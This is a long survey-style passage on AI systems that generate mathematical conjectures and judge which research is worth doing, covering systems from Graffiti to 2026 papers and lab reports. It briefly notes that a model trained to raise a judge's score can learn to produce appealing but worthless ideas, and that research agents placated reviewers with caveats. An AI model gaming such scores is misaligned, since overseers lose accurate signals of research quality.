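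One of Graffiti's conjectures was that the average distance between two points of a connected graph is at most the size of the largest set of points with no two joined. For four points joined in a row, the six distances are 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, which average about 1.67, and the largest such set has two points. Fan Chung proved the conjecture in 1988. Fajtlowicz circulated a running list of the program's conjectures, and mathematicians including Erdős wrote dozens of papers about them. TxGraffiti, an updated version of this approach, dates from 2017, according to Yang-Hui He (2025) in *Mathematics*.

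Simon Colton's HR, which he named after Hardy and Ramanujan, followed in the late 1990s. It built new concepts by applying a few general rules to old ones, such as counting the objects that satisfy a condition. It then looked for concepts that seemed equivalent or incompatible, and passed the resulting conjectures to a theorem prover. It used a weighted set of measures of interest to choose which concepts to develop. HR's best-known product is the refactorable numbers, which are divisible by their own number of divisors (12 has six divisors, and six divides 12). Two mathematicians had already defined these numbers in 1990. In 2002 Joshua Zelinsky proved part of a conjecture that Colton himself had made about how common they are.

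The Ramanujan Machine, which researchers at the Technion in Israel described in *Nature* in 2021, searches for formulas for constants such as π and e. One of them is

e = 3 − 1/(4 − 2/(5 − 3/(6 − 4/(7 − …))))

The program calculates many such fractions and, separately, simple expressions in the constant, then looks for values that agree. It checks each match to many more digits. With a million values on each side there are 10¹² pairs, so about 100 pairs would agree to ten digits by chance, but almost certainly none would agree to 50. The check reliably removes false matches, but it doesn't measure how interesting a formula is. Other mathematicians soon proved many of the formulas, and the number theorist Frank Calegari objected that early examples followed easily from classical results.

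Graffiti prompted the most work by others, although its filter checked only whether a conjecture held for the known examples and improved on earlier conjectures, not whether it was deep or beautiful. Those checks may have been enough because Fajtlowicz had chosen quantities that graph theorists already cared about.

### Measures of interest and how they fail

Researchers have proposed many measures of how interesting a concept or statement is. The table lists five of the main ideas, all simple to write down. L is a length in bits.

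| Measure | In symbols | What gets a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 1 − (concepts with the same examples ÷ all known concepts) | A concept that picks out objects no other concept picks out |
| Surprise | −log₂ p(s) | A statement s to which a model of existing knowledge gave a low probability p |
| Compression | L(other proofs without t) − L(other proofs with t) − L(t) | A theorem t that shortens other proofs by more than its own length |
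| Difficulty for a prover | 1 − k/n | A statement that a prover proves in few (k) of its n attempts |
| Later use | Later proofs that use t ÷ all later proofs | A theorem that many later proofs need |

HR used a version of novelty and several other simple measures. Parsimony is 1 divided by the number of inputs and outputs a concept has. Applicability is the share of known objects that satisfy the concept, and comprehensibility is 1 divided by the number of steps HR took to construct the concept.

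These three measures can easily reward a worthless concept. Suppose a program knows the numbers from 1 to 10 and compares "n is prime" with "n equals n". Each has one input, so each gets 1 for parsimony. Four of the ten numbers are prime, so primality gets 0.4 for applicability. "n equals n" gets 1 because it is true of all ten, though this also means it can't distinguish one number from another. Primality takes three steps to construct from multiplication (define divisibility, count the divisors, require exactly two), so it gets 0.33 for comprehensibility. "n equals n" takes one step and gets 1. In total, primality scores 1.73 and "n equals n" scores 3.

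Other measures, such as surprise and difficulty, fail in different ways. If a model gave every digit an equal chance, the 20 digits of √2 that begin at the trillionth decimal place would carry about 66 bits of surprise, but so would any other 20 digits. A pointless question, such as what the last digit of the googolth prime is, would get the maximum score for difficulty because a prover would fail at every attempt.

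A measure based on compression handles the digits of √2 better, because knowing them shortens hardly any other proofs. *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician* (2024) treats a body of theorems as good if it takes few bits to describe and lets a prover reach many new theorems in a few steps. For instance, a 200-bit lemma that saves 30 bits in each of 50 proofs saves a net 1,300 bits. A lemma's value depends on which theorems people already know and on which ones they will want to prove later, which the founder of a new field can't know.

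Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, ask whether past improvements in compression predict future ones. They prove, for idealised models of computation, that expected future progress depends exponentially on how recent the last breakthrough was. If this held in mathematics, a program could sensibly favour lines of work that had recently produced results. But their experiments used abstract computing systems, and such a program would have neglected any problem on which nobody made progress for decades before it was solved.

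*What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) tests several measures against three ways of labelling important theorems. Given an important theorem and another theorem picked at random, novelty alone ranked the important one higher with a probability of 0.57, 0.51 or 0.47, depending on the labels, where guessing would give 0.5. A prover also made 32 attempts at each of 8,539 theorems. Its failures gave some information about importance, but this mostly overlapped with the information from the length of the existing proof. The prover was small, so difficulty for a stronger system might be more informative.

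Judging a theorem by its later use is again slow, and that use also depends on the theorem's position. *What makes a theorem interesting?* finds that a theorem's position in its file correlates with how much other proofs use it. This makes sense, because more later proofs can use an early lemma, whatever its mathematical value.

### A program that learns what to pursue

Tsoukalas and colleagues had a language model write many candidate measures, rather than choosing one by hand, and kept the ones that led to good mathematics. They built an environment called FERMAT in which a program develops a small theory as a network of definitions, conjectures and theorems, with links that record how the program made each one.

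At every step the program can add a definition, state a conjecture or try to settle one. Nine rules make definitions. One turns "x times z equals y" into "some z exists for which x times z equals y", which is the definition of divisibility. Four rules make conjectures, for example that one condition implies another or that nothing satisfies a given condition. The program uses an existing prover, Z3, for conjectures in number theory and a separate prover, written by the team, for those in finite fields.

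The program earns 1 point each time it produces an item on a hidden list and nothing otherwise. For number theory, the list has 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory textbook, ranging from basic facts about equality to Goldbach's conjecture. For the finite field with 27 elements, the team compiled a list of 67 items. These points are too rare to guide every step, so the program also needs an interestingness function, which scores each new item and helps decide which ones to develop.

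The team's method for finding this function, EvoAbstract, extends FunSearch. GPT-4o-mini reads some of the best functions so far, each a short Python program, and writes new ones. The method tests each new function in 16 runs and keeps four separate populations to preserve variety. The search lasts 64 rounds. After every eight, the language model also picks out useful pieces of the best functions and adds them to a library for later functions to use.

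The table shows the average number of listed items that programs found in 60-second runs. The three starting points were zero, the successor function and equality; basic arithmetic; and the finite field.

| What guided the program | From zero and successor | From arithmetic | In the finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| HR's comprehensibility | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
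| HR's measures with equal weights | 6.57 | 5.93 | 3.93 |
| Best of 64 functions written by GPT-4o | 8.21 | 9.45 | 3.50 |
| FunSearch | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

Learning clearly helped, since the functions evolved from basic arithmetic found more than two and a half times as many items as the best of HR's measures. There is no good evidence that EvoAbstract's library of reusable pieces helped, because FunSearch, which lacks one, did better from two of the three starting points. EvoAbstract had a small lead from arithmetic, but with a standard deviation of 10.5 over four runs.

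Starting from zero and successor, the program reached addition, multiplication, divisibility and the function that counts a number's divisors. Starting from arithmetic, it also reached powers and the primes. But its best average was only 13% of the textbook list. It found few of the conjectures on the lists and never found the basic fact that adding any element of the finite field to itself three times gives zero. By the time it reached the primes, its theory usually contained so much else that it did little with them. Like the toy example above, the learned functions scored equality too highly, which produced many redundant or empty statements.

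The reward is a bigger limitation for original research. A program gets points only for mathematics that a textbook author has already judged worth including, so it would get none for a new concept, however good. The team also used the same lists to select the functions and to report their scores. The experiment shows that a program can learn what makes elementary concepts worth developing when someone supplies a list of good outcomes, but not that the learned function would recognise a good concept in a field without such a list.

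### Twenty candidates for the next Riemann hypothesis

*LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures*, posted by Wong, Zeng and colleagues in July 2026, describes a pipeline meant to find questions whose answers could reorganise a research area. OpenAI's GPT Pro receives a description of a mathematical region, including known patterns and partial results, and proposes conjectures about it. A second prompt then has the same model critique each conjecture and give it up to ten points for foundationality (how basic the structure is that it addresses), novelty and potential significance.

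In the last stage, the pipeline writes each conjecture as a formal statement and checks that Lean can read it. It then runs two automatic tools, one that looks for a library theorem that settles the statement directly and one that tries routine proof steps. If both fail, the pipeline counts this in the conjecture's favour. All 20 candidates passed every check.

The perfect score means very little because the formal statements have almost no mathematical content. The highest-rated candidate, C013, concerns random constraint problems, in which one tries to satisfy many randomly chosen conditions at once. In Lean it becomes roughly the statement that if an object belongs to the class labelled "C013.object_class" and has several other labelled properties, then the relation labelled "C013.relation" holds. The labels have no mathematical definitions, so Lean would accept a statement of this form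 about any subject. The automatic tools can't prove this one because they have no facts about the labels to use.

Two of the 20 entries, C012 and C017, passed the formal checks even though they are lists of possible research directions and, as Wong and colleagues say, not single conjectures. GPT Pro gave both entries 2 out of 10 on every scale, compared with 8.5 on every scale for C013, so its scores did separate the emptiest entries from the rest. But GPT Pro also wrote the conjectures, and the results include no ratings from mathematicians, so the scores only show how it rated its own proposals.

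Human experts did review the output of another 2026 system. *Can LLM generate interesting mathematical research problems?* (2026) describes an agent that posed 665 problems in differential geometry. Many were new to the experts and had some research value, but they were "not so exciting", and none resembled the Poincaré conjecture. This result is less impressive than 20 passes out of 20, but more credible because experts reviewed the output.

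### Systems that state conjectures and test them

Several newer systems try to settle their own conjectures, which removes some of the false and trivial ones. *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026) describes LeanConjecturer, which has a language model propose statements based on Lean's library and then discards any that Lean can't read or that a simple tactic can prove. *AutoGraphForge* (2026) generates conjectures in graph theory, as Graffiti did, and had 6,522 left after trying to refute them. Its developers had built a proving stage but had not yet run it on these conjectures. They expect the main obstacle to be that existing provers have not been trained on the unusual quantities in the conjectures.

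*MECA* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) develops each conjecture together with arguments that support part of it. An agent records each argument's assumptions, what it proves and what is still missing. In one example, the argument shows that two calculations give similar results if both stay within a certain region, but whether they do is still unproved. Other agents criticise the conjecture and its arguments, and the system drops conjectures that look already settled. This is a sensible way to avoid hopeless or overly easy questions, because each remaining conjecture comes with partial progress and a definite obstacle.

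The team ran a separate automated prover on 100 of these conjectures for five hours each. It proved 35, refuted 11 and left 54 open. The team attributed 44 of the open cases to technical difficulty and the other ten to defective statements. The statements were therefore mostly usable, but we can infer little from this about how many were worth proving.

In another test, the system tried to reconstruct the main results of 20 papers published after 2023, using seven earlier papers for each. It scored 69 out of 100 for matching the real results, while a simpler system that drafted and revised scored 48. This is closer to a test of foresight, but people chose the earlier papers with the target result in mind, which gave the system much of its direction. The language model may also have seen some of the later results in training, although that would probably have helped both systems.

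The most substantial results come from the system PatternMiner (Zeng, Hasan and colleagues, 2026). A person gives an AI agent a broad objective in algebraic combinatorics, a field that connects algebra with counting. The agent computes many examples and trains a small model to predict some property of them. It then checks which features mattered to the model's predictions, turns the pattern into a conjecture and searches for counterexamples. If it finds any, it revises the conjecture or trains another model. It can attempt a proof at any point.

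The team ran it on five problems from a well-known survey by Richard Stanley and report new theorems on four. One problem concerns whole numbers called Schubert structure constants, which count certain nested sequences of spaces, such as a point on a line in a plane. Knowing when such a number is zero is often useful. A common kind of test checks only some of the dimensions in the sequence. If the conditions already conflict there, the number must be zero. The agent kept finding zeros that the test caught only when it covered five dimensions, then six, then seven. PatternMiner eventually proved that no fixed number of dimensions is enough to detect every zero.

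The agent needed human help to arrive at the general question behind that theorem. It had found the pattern but kept collecting larger and larger examples until the researchers told it to look for a construction that worked for every size. Zeng and colleagues list such repetitive search among the system's main failures. Agents also misapplied published theorems because they missed conditions stated elsewhere in the same papers.

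Examining the small models seems to help. In one experiment, two agents saw the same predictions from a trained model, and one also saw how changing part of the model affected those predictions. That agent's rule worked on 214 of 249 new pairs of examples, while the other agent's rule worked on 174. The comparison with ordinary language models is much weaker, because those models got one 15-minute attempt at each problem.

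PatternMiner also shows how quickly a machine's question can become obsolete. On another of Stanley's problems, it proved several restrictions on any counterexample of a certain size to a conjecture about Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials, and proposed a new inequality that would rule out such counterexamples. OpenAI resolved the whole conjecture after the team had submitted the paper, so the result no longer mattered much.

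All these systems receive at least a subject from a person, but some go a good way beyond it. In *Moonshine* (2026), an agent started from the Jacobian conjecture and, instead of trying to settle it, formulated a related "Neural Jacobian Conjecture" about a class of neural networks. Nobody had supplied that statement. Its value is a separate matter, and here the newest systems still mostly rely on language models. In *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (2026), a reviewing agent scores interest, ambition and the need for new methods from 1 to 3. Another scale reserves its top score for conjectures that would significantly advance understanding of their area, which is a reasonable standard but also the very thing that nobody knows how to check. (First Proof's organisers left conjectures out of their benchmark for a similar reason.)

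### The Birch test and the murmurations

Yang-Hui He describes a stricter standard for machine discovery, the Birch test, named after the number theorist Bryan Birch. To pass, a discovery must be automatic, meaning that people do not choose the data, the literature or the algorithm; interpretable, meaning that experts can understand the statement; and non-trivial, meaning that it matters to the scientific community. In November 2025, he thought that three discoveries had come close but none had passed.

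One of the three is the murmurations of elliptic curves, which He himself helped to discover. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions of an equation such as y² = x³ − x. Its rank measures how many independent ways there are to generate infinitely many rational solutions. Number theorists also count the solutions when they keep only remainders after division by a prime p. If there are N of them, including one extra point "at infinity", the trace is

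a(p) = p + 1 − N

For this curve and p = 5, there are seven ordinary solutions and the point at infinity, so N = 8 and a(5) = −2.

Ju and Dong recount that the researchers turned each curve into a list of such traces and trained a simple classifier to predict its rank. The classifier worked surprisingly well, and to find out why, they used a standard method for finding the main directions of variation in data. They then grouped curves that had the same rank and similar conductors, which are numbers that measure a curve's complexity, and plotted the average trace for each prime. The averages rose and fell in waves, a pattern the researchers called murmurations, after the shapes that flocks of starlings make.

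Murmurations easily pass two parts of the test. They are interpretable, because anyone who can read a graph can see the pattern and experts can state it precisely. They are also non-trivial. Other mathematicians have studied them in depth, and Nina Zubrilina proved a formula for similar waves in a related family of functions. Yang-Hui He says the murmuration conjectures themselves are still open.

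The discovery clearly fails the remaining requirement. People chose elliptic curves, the traces, the classifier and the method for analysing it, and they decided which averages to plot. The classifier's success was valuable because it showed them that the traces contained more information about rank than they had expected, which gave them a reason to investigate. But the classifier only predicted ranks, and a person had to turn its success into a question. Ju and Dong consider deep mathematical insight indispensable for this step in general.

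PatternMiner automates much of that step, since an agent chooses the small models, inspects them and writes the conjectures. It still fails the Birch test on automation, because people chose Stanley's problems and redirected the search. Its results are interpretable, and at least one is non-trivial by a modest standard, since it proved two conjectures that mathematicians had published in 2026. PatternMiner is more automated than the discovery of the murmurations was, but it has had less influence so far.

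The test is useful for separating these achievements, but it is too slow for the feedback that training would need. Mathematicians have to decide whether a discovery matters, and they could judge the murmurations confidently only after others had worked on them. Passing the test also wouldn't establish an AI-originated research programme, because a single significant conjecture might lead to one proof and nothing more.

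### How many questions others have taken up

Graffiti has the strongest record of any program that wrote its own conjectures, and other mathematicians have written dozens of papers about them. HR's refactorable numbers led to a handful of papers, and other people proved formulas from the Ramanujan Machine. AM led mostly to debate about the program itself. The murmurations have become a small field of study, although people posed the question.

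The recent systems have produced far more candidates. Four of the 2026 collections described above contain 7,307 questions in total (6,522, 665, 100 and 20). There is no sign yet that outside mathematicians have built on any of them, but the oldest of the four dates only from March, and it also took time for mathematicians to read Fajtlowicz's conjectures. A list of thousands may attract readers less easily, because a mathematician still has to work out which questions are worth working on.

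Even Graffiti did not start a research programme in the full sense. Mathematicians proved or refuted its inequalities one at a time, and those inequalities used concepts that Fajtlowicz had given the program. The murmurations come closest to a sustained line of work that began with machine learning, but people supplied both the data and the question.

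## Whether models can learn to judge which research is worth doing

Programs can now generate more mathematical questions than mathematicians have time to read, so a model that could rank those questions well would be useful even if it never posed any itself. Since 2025, several teams have trained or tested models as judges of research. Most of their evidence comes from AI research, where papers are plentiful and experiments often give results within weeks.

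### Judging which method will work

Many of these studies compare ideas in pairs, because it is easier to say which of two ideas is better than to score one alone. Researchers collect pairs of papers or proposals and label the better one in each, using experimental results, citation counts or an expert's choice. They then ask a model to predict the labels, sometimes after training it on thousands of other pairs.

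*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) used experimental results to label pairs of methods. The methods in each pair had the same goal, such as getting round a chatbot's safety rules. One paper had compared both on at least three benchmarks, and the team labelled the method that won on more of them as the better one. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it a tool for finding earlier papers. They then tested it on 1,585 pairs, each with at least one method too recent to be in GPT-4.1's original training data.

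The model saw every pair in both orders and got credit only if it chose the right method both times. The trained system scored 77%. Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, roughly what someone would get by picking a method at random for each pair and keeping that choice when the order was reversed.

Wen and colleagues also gave 45 of the pairs to 25 language-processing researchers. Five researchers judged each pair, and their majority vote was right on 22 pairs, while the system was right on 29. A lead of seven pairs is too small to show how much better the system is. But the researchers did no better than chance in their own field, so predicting what will work is evidently hard for people too.

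GPT-4.1 scored 77% on these predictions after training on the answers alone, but only 48% after training that also had it write out its reasoning. Wen and colleagues suspect that the reasoning was too poor to learn from. GPT-4.1 therefore learned some research judgement without the stated rules that Poincaré thought a machine would need.

The most realistic test used 33 unpublished comparisons between a new idea and an existing method. The system got 21 right, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is modest evidence that the skill extends to new ideas. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies a similar method to much smaller models, using results from public leaderboards.

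In all these comparisons, someone had already chosen the goal and a way to measure success. The mathematical equivalent would be predicting which of two approaches will prove a given theorem. That skill is valuable, but it applies only after a problem has been posed.

### Predicting citations

Citations are closer to a measure of whether a topic was worth studying. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define a paper's potential impact as the total number of citations that it can be expected to receive,

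I = E[c₁] + E[c₂] + E[c₃] + …

where cₜ is the number of new citations in year t. Nobody can observe this sum, so they used the citations that each paper had received so far. From 2.1 million papers they made 720,341 pairs, matching the two papers by field and date so that a model couldn't succeed just by preferring older papers or larger fields. One paper in each pair had significantly more citations than the other.

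The judge reads the titles and abstracts of two papers, reasons about them and picks one paper. Reinforcement learning trains it by rewarding correct choices. The table shows results on 1,000 test pairs for a judge built from Qwen3-30B, a model anyone can download and modify. As before, an answer counted only if the judge chose correctly with the papers shown in both orders.

| Judge | All fields | Mathematics |
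|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B before training | 69.7% | 79.9% |
| Trained on all fields | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Trained on computer science only | 76.4% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, with no special training | 81.6% | 84.8% |

This is the best evidence here that a model can learn something about the reception of mathematics. The trained judge scored 86.5% on mathematics papers from 2025, after the training period, so it wasn't relying only on memory. Its advantage also persisted when both papers being compared were linked to the same professor, which makes it less likely that the judge simply recognised famous authors' work.

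The models improved partly by becoming more consistent. Under the two-order rule, a model that guesses at random each time scores 25%, and one that always picks the first paper scores zero. The smallest model in the study scored 5.3% before training, far below chance, so much of its improvement to 61.9% must have come from learning to ignore the order of the papers. Consistency probably accounts for less of the improvement in Qwen3-30B, which started much higher.

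The skill carries over between fields, though how much depends on the model. Training on computer science alone raised Qwen3-30B's mathematics score by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 9.8 for training on all fields. For Qwen2.5-32B, the gains were 13.7 and 13.2 points, so training on computer science alone worked just as well. However, a mathematical abstract usually includes the result, so the judge has evidence that the question had an answer, which a mathematician choosing a question lacks. Tong and colleagues' judge also only had to separate papers with clearly different citation counts, which is easier than choosing between two respectable research directions.

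### When people carried out the ideas

A proposal can impress experts and still lead to disappointing research. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang tested how often this happens by having people carry out the proposals. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea about language models, within the researcher's preferred topics. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper about it. They could change details of the experiments but not the central method.

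Other experts had already rated the ideas as proposals. Fifty-eight reviewers then rated the finished projects without knowing who had written the ideas. The table gives average ratings out of 10.

| Rating | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
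| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost their lead on every rating, and the human ideas finished slightly ahead. The overall score fell by 1.98 points for the AI ideas and 0.63 for the human ideas, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004). But with only 43 projects, the final differences between the two groups were not statistically significant when each project counted once. The study therefore shows that experts had overrated the AI ideas more than the human ones, but not that the AI ideas were worse.

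The ratings of proposals also correlated weakly with the ratings of finished projects in most cases, and the correlation for how exciting experts found AI ideas was moderately negative. A model trained to predict experts' ratings of proposals would have learned to favour many ideas that later disappointed them.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so newer models may write much better proposals. The point about first impressions depends less on the model, because people made those judgements. Mathematicians might judge proposals in their field better or worse. Paying someone to work on a proposal for 103 hours would not test this, because that is rarely long enough to learn where a mathematical direction leads.

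### Choosing the next step

Several studies from autumn 2026 test newer models on choices made earlier in research. In *rTaste* (2026), each model proposed five first experiments that would need few resources, and three other language models audited the results. Four larger models averaged about three acceptable experiments in five, while two smaller ones averaged about one. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol produced most of the non-obvious experiments that went beyond the starting paper. Organising copies of a model into a research team did not measurably help.

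Stronger models made better suggestions, which is encouraging for the extended forecast, but the auditors were language models too. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts, includes a task with a more objective check. A system chooses documents for training a small language model in nine languages, and a fixed program does the training. The score depends on how well the trained model predicts text, not on anyone's opinion of the choice, but there is no such check for choices of mathematical question.

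Models still make some choices for irrelevant reasons. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) gave 14 models 502 two-choice questions and found that many changed their answers when the two options were swapped. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) ran a similar test, asking eight models to choose what to study next after reading about existing research. Some choices depended on the order of the options. In other cases, the models consistently preferred a direction other than the one recommended in the paper they had read about. These disagreements are more interesting because the recommended direction might not be the best next step.

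*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares models' proposals with what researchers went on to publish. A match shows that a model predicted what researchers would do, but not that the idea was good. A proposal that matches nothing published might still be a good direction that everyone missed, so experts also rated some of these proposals without knowing their source. They considered them less feasible and less likely to succeed than human papers that the models hadn't anticipated. This suggests that the models' unmatched proposals are weaker as well as unusual. However, the comparison favours people because ideas that reach publication have usually worked at least once.

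### What AI companies report about their own research

AI companies have large incentives to let their models choose what to research if the models do it well. Outsiders can't check most of what the companies have disclosed. In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI wrote that people "still set our research priorities" and "judge which ideas and results to pursue". It said it had built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

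OpenAI also reported that very little of the text its coding agents produce is high-level planning. This doesn't show that the agents have little influence on plans, because a decision takes far fewer words than a program. The statement about priorities is better evidence of how much influence they have.

Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, "leads" means that AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. AI would identify the problem itself only at the next level, full autonomy, which Anthropic says Claude has not reached in any area it measured. The 26% therefore measures how much work Claude does on tasks that people have set. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*,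 Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risk.

Anthropic has published one direct measurement of research judgement. For *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), its staff found 129 moments in real working sessions when a researcher had taken a detour. They showed Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's in 51% of cases for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, and in 64% for Mythos Preview, from April 2026.

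The improvement in five months is informative because both models faced the same moments. But 64% doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, since the staff had picked moments when the researcher chose badly. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Suppose that figure holds for Mythos Preview and that researchers choose badly in a share p of all such moments. The model would then win

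0.64p + 0.20(1 − p)

of the comparisons, which is more than half only if p is above 68%. Experienced researchers presumably don't go wrong that often.

Anthropic suggests that research taste may be another ability that AI lacks for a while and then acquires, as happened with explaining jokes. The trend on the 129 moments fits this. However, choosing the next step in an investigation is much less ambitious than choosing what to investigate. In the same publication, Anthropic still lists "choosing which problems matter" among people's advantages.

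### Research with and without a score

The same publication describes a project in which Claude-based agents studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed all their own experiments. The score was the share of the performance gap closed between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, although the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

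Agents did much worse in an independent study without such a score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers, so that the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the "personas" that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tables of data is given data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and computing power for experiments. Some of the original authors then graded its papers as they would conference submissions.

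The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways.

The agents' main problem was that they gave up on their first ideas too soon, after weak tests on small datasets. The original authors said those ideas resembled their own early approaches. In the study of personas, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other study, it tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal would help. One of the graders, Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

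AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults as the human graders, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their claims, and they gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewing tool. If AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, developers could use them to train better agents. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether AI reviewers can do this, because a reviewer that rejects everything would also have rejected these two papers.

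Two papers are a small sample, and the graders, who had already answered the questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written the submissions. Still, the contrast with Anthropic's project fits the verifiability explanation. Agents with a score could see which of their choices had helped, while agents without one had to decide whether a failed experiment meant a wrong idea or a poor test. Mathematics lies between these cases, because a proof checker prevents an agent from mistaking a failed proof for a finished one but doesn't show whether the agent should persist with an approach.

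### Approval and fruitfulness

Most of the labels in these studies record approval, such as a citation, a good review or an author's recommendation. Approval and fruitfulness often go together, since people tend to cite work they build on, but they can differ in ways that matter a lot for starting a research programme.

Citations follow fashion, partly because a paper in a crowded field has more readers who could cite it. The reasons that Tong and colleagues' judge gave for one successful prediction include "citation momentum", which is about a paper's audience more than its content. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) criticises citations for their delay and for reflecting the prestige of journals, and instead uses the journal that accepted each paper as the label. This label is available sooner, but it reflects the judgement of only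 a few editors and referees, and nobody has shown that the method works in mathematics.

Tong and colleagues' judge also gets no examples of questions that nobody pursued, because every pair it compares consists of existing papers. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some papers attract few citations at first and become influential much later. A model trained on early citations would learn to rank such papers low, although they may be the most useful examples of how to recognise a new field.

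Optimising for the label makes these errors worse. Suppose a judge scores each idea by adding its real worth to its fashionable appeal, and that the two are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. This judge would pick the better of two random ideas 75% of the time. If it picked the best of 1,000 existing ideas, its choice would average 2.3 standard deviations above the mean in real worth, compared with 3.2 for a perfect judge. So an imperfect judge can filter existing ideas very well. But if appeal is easier to produce than worth, a model trained to raise the score can learn to write ideas with more appeal and no more worth.

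Tong and colleagues' next experiment shows signs of this. They used a citation-trained judge to train a model that proposes follow-ups to highly cited papers. Each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won against the model's other ideas for the same paper. Three language models chose the trained model's ideas over those of its untrained version for 81.5% of the papers. When the team trained the model using a judge with no citation training, the figure was still 73%. Most of the improvement over 50% therefore didn't require citation data. The model may have learned to propose better research or to write what language models rate highly, and nobody can tell which without carrying out the ideas.

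Human referees share many of these faults. Kirgis and colleagues describe tests at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. Wen and colleagues' experts predicted no better than chance, and the experts in Si and colleagues' study overrated AI proposals. Researchers also learn to write what referees like. Since people can't reliably identify fruitful work in advance, it would be unfair to demand that a model do so.

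This is a good reply to anyone who thinks imperfect labels make AI judges useless. For ordinary decisions about which paper to read or which experiment to run first, a model may only need to be about as good as a referee, and cheaper. The reply is weaker for new research programmes. Different referees make different mistakes, so an author can take a rejected idea to another journal, but copies of one model would tend to reject the same idea everywhere. Language models may also have their own bias. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that their reviews focus more on technical validity and less on novelty than experts' reviews do.

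People who start research programmes often don't need a referee's approval first. An AI system that discarded every question with a low predicted score would never work against the trend in its field the way Thurston did. Developers could reserve part of the system's budget for low-scoring questions, and the results would also show them which worthwhile questions the judge had scored too low.

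## How cheap proofs change the choice of questions

An AI system that can attempt a problem in a few hours loses much less by choosing badly than a mathematician who expects to spend five years on one, so easier solving might make taste in choosing problems less necessary. Terence Tao has argued nearly the opposite, that easier solving is using up the good questions and making new ones harder to find.

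### Attempting everything

Someone could try to replace taste with this procedure:

1. Generate thousands of precise questions without worrying much about their quality.
2. Attempt all of them.
3. Keep the answers that help to settle other questions or that connect separate fields.
4. Generate more questions around those answers, and repeat.

Poincaré thought mathematicians needed a sense of beauty because there are far too many combinations to examine. A cheap solver can examine many more of them. Suppose that one in ten of an expert's questions is fruitful, compared with one in 1,000 of a program's. To find one fruitful question, the expert has to try about ten and the program about 1,000. At $2 each, slightly more than Jenne and colleagues typically paid per conjecture in each pass, the program's attempts cost $2,000, which would pay an expert for only a short time. On these numbers, a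 program that chooses questions poorly wastes some money but can still find good ones.

The procedure could also shorten the wait for a verdict on a question, because a fast solver could do some of the follow-up work in days.

The closest real example is OpenAI's October release, which contained 372 groups of results from about 4,000 problems. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. But people had written the problems, and the release went no further than answering them.

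OpenAI published only the answers it judged significant enough, so the 9% success rate that Tao points out in Kenh14's *Sợ AI cướp công, các nhà toán học hàng đầu thế giới* is harder to interpret. The true rate could be higher if the model also solved some problems whose answers OpenAI considered too minor to release.

The release lacks a reliable way to recognise which answers matter. Epoch AI has the same difficulty with its benchmark of unsolved problems. *About FrontierMath* (2026) explains that the organisation relies on mathematicians' opinions to sort these problems by significance.

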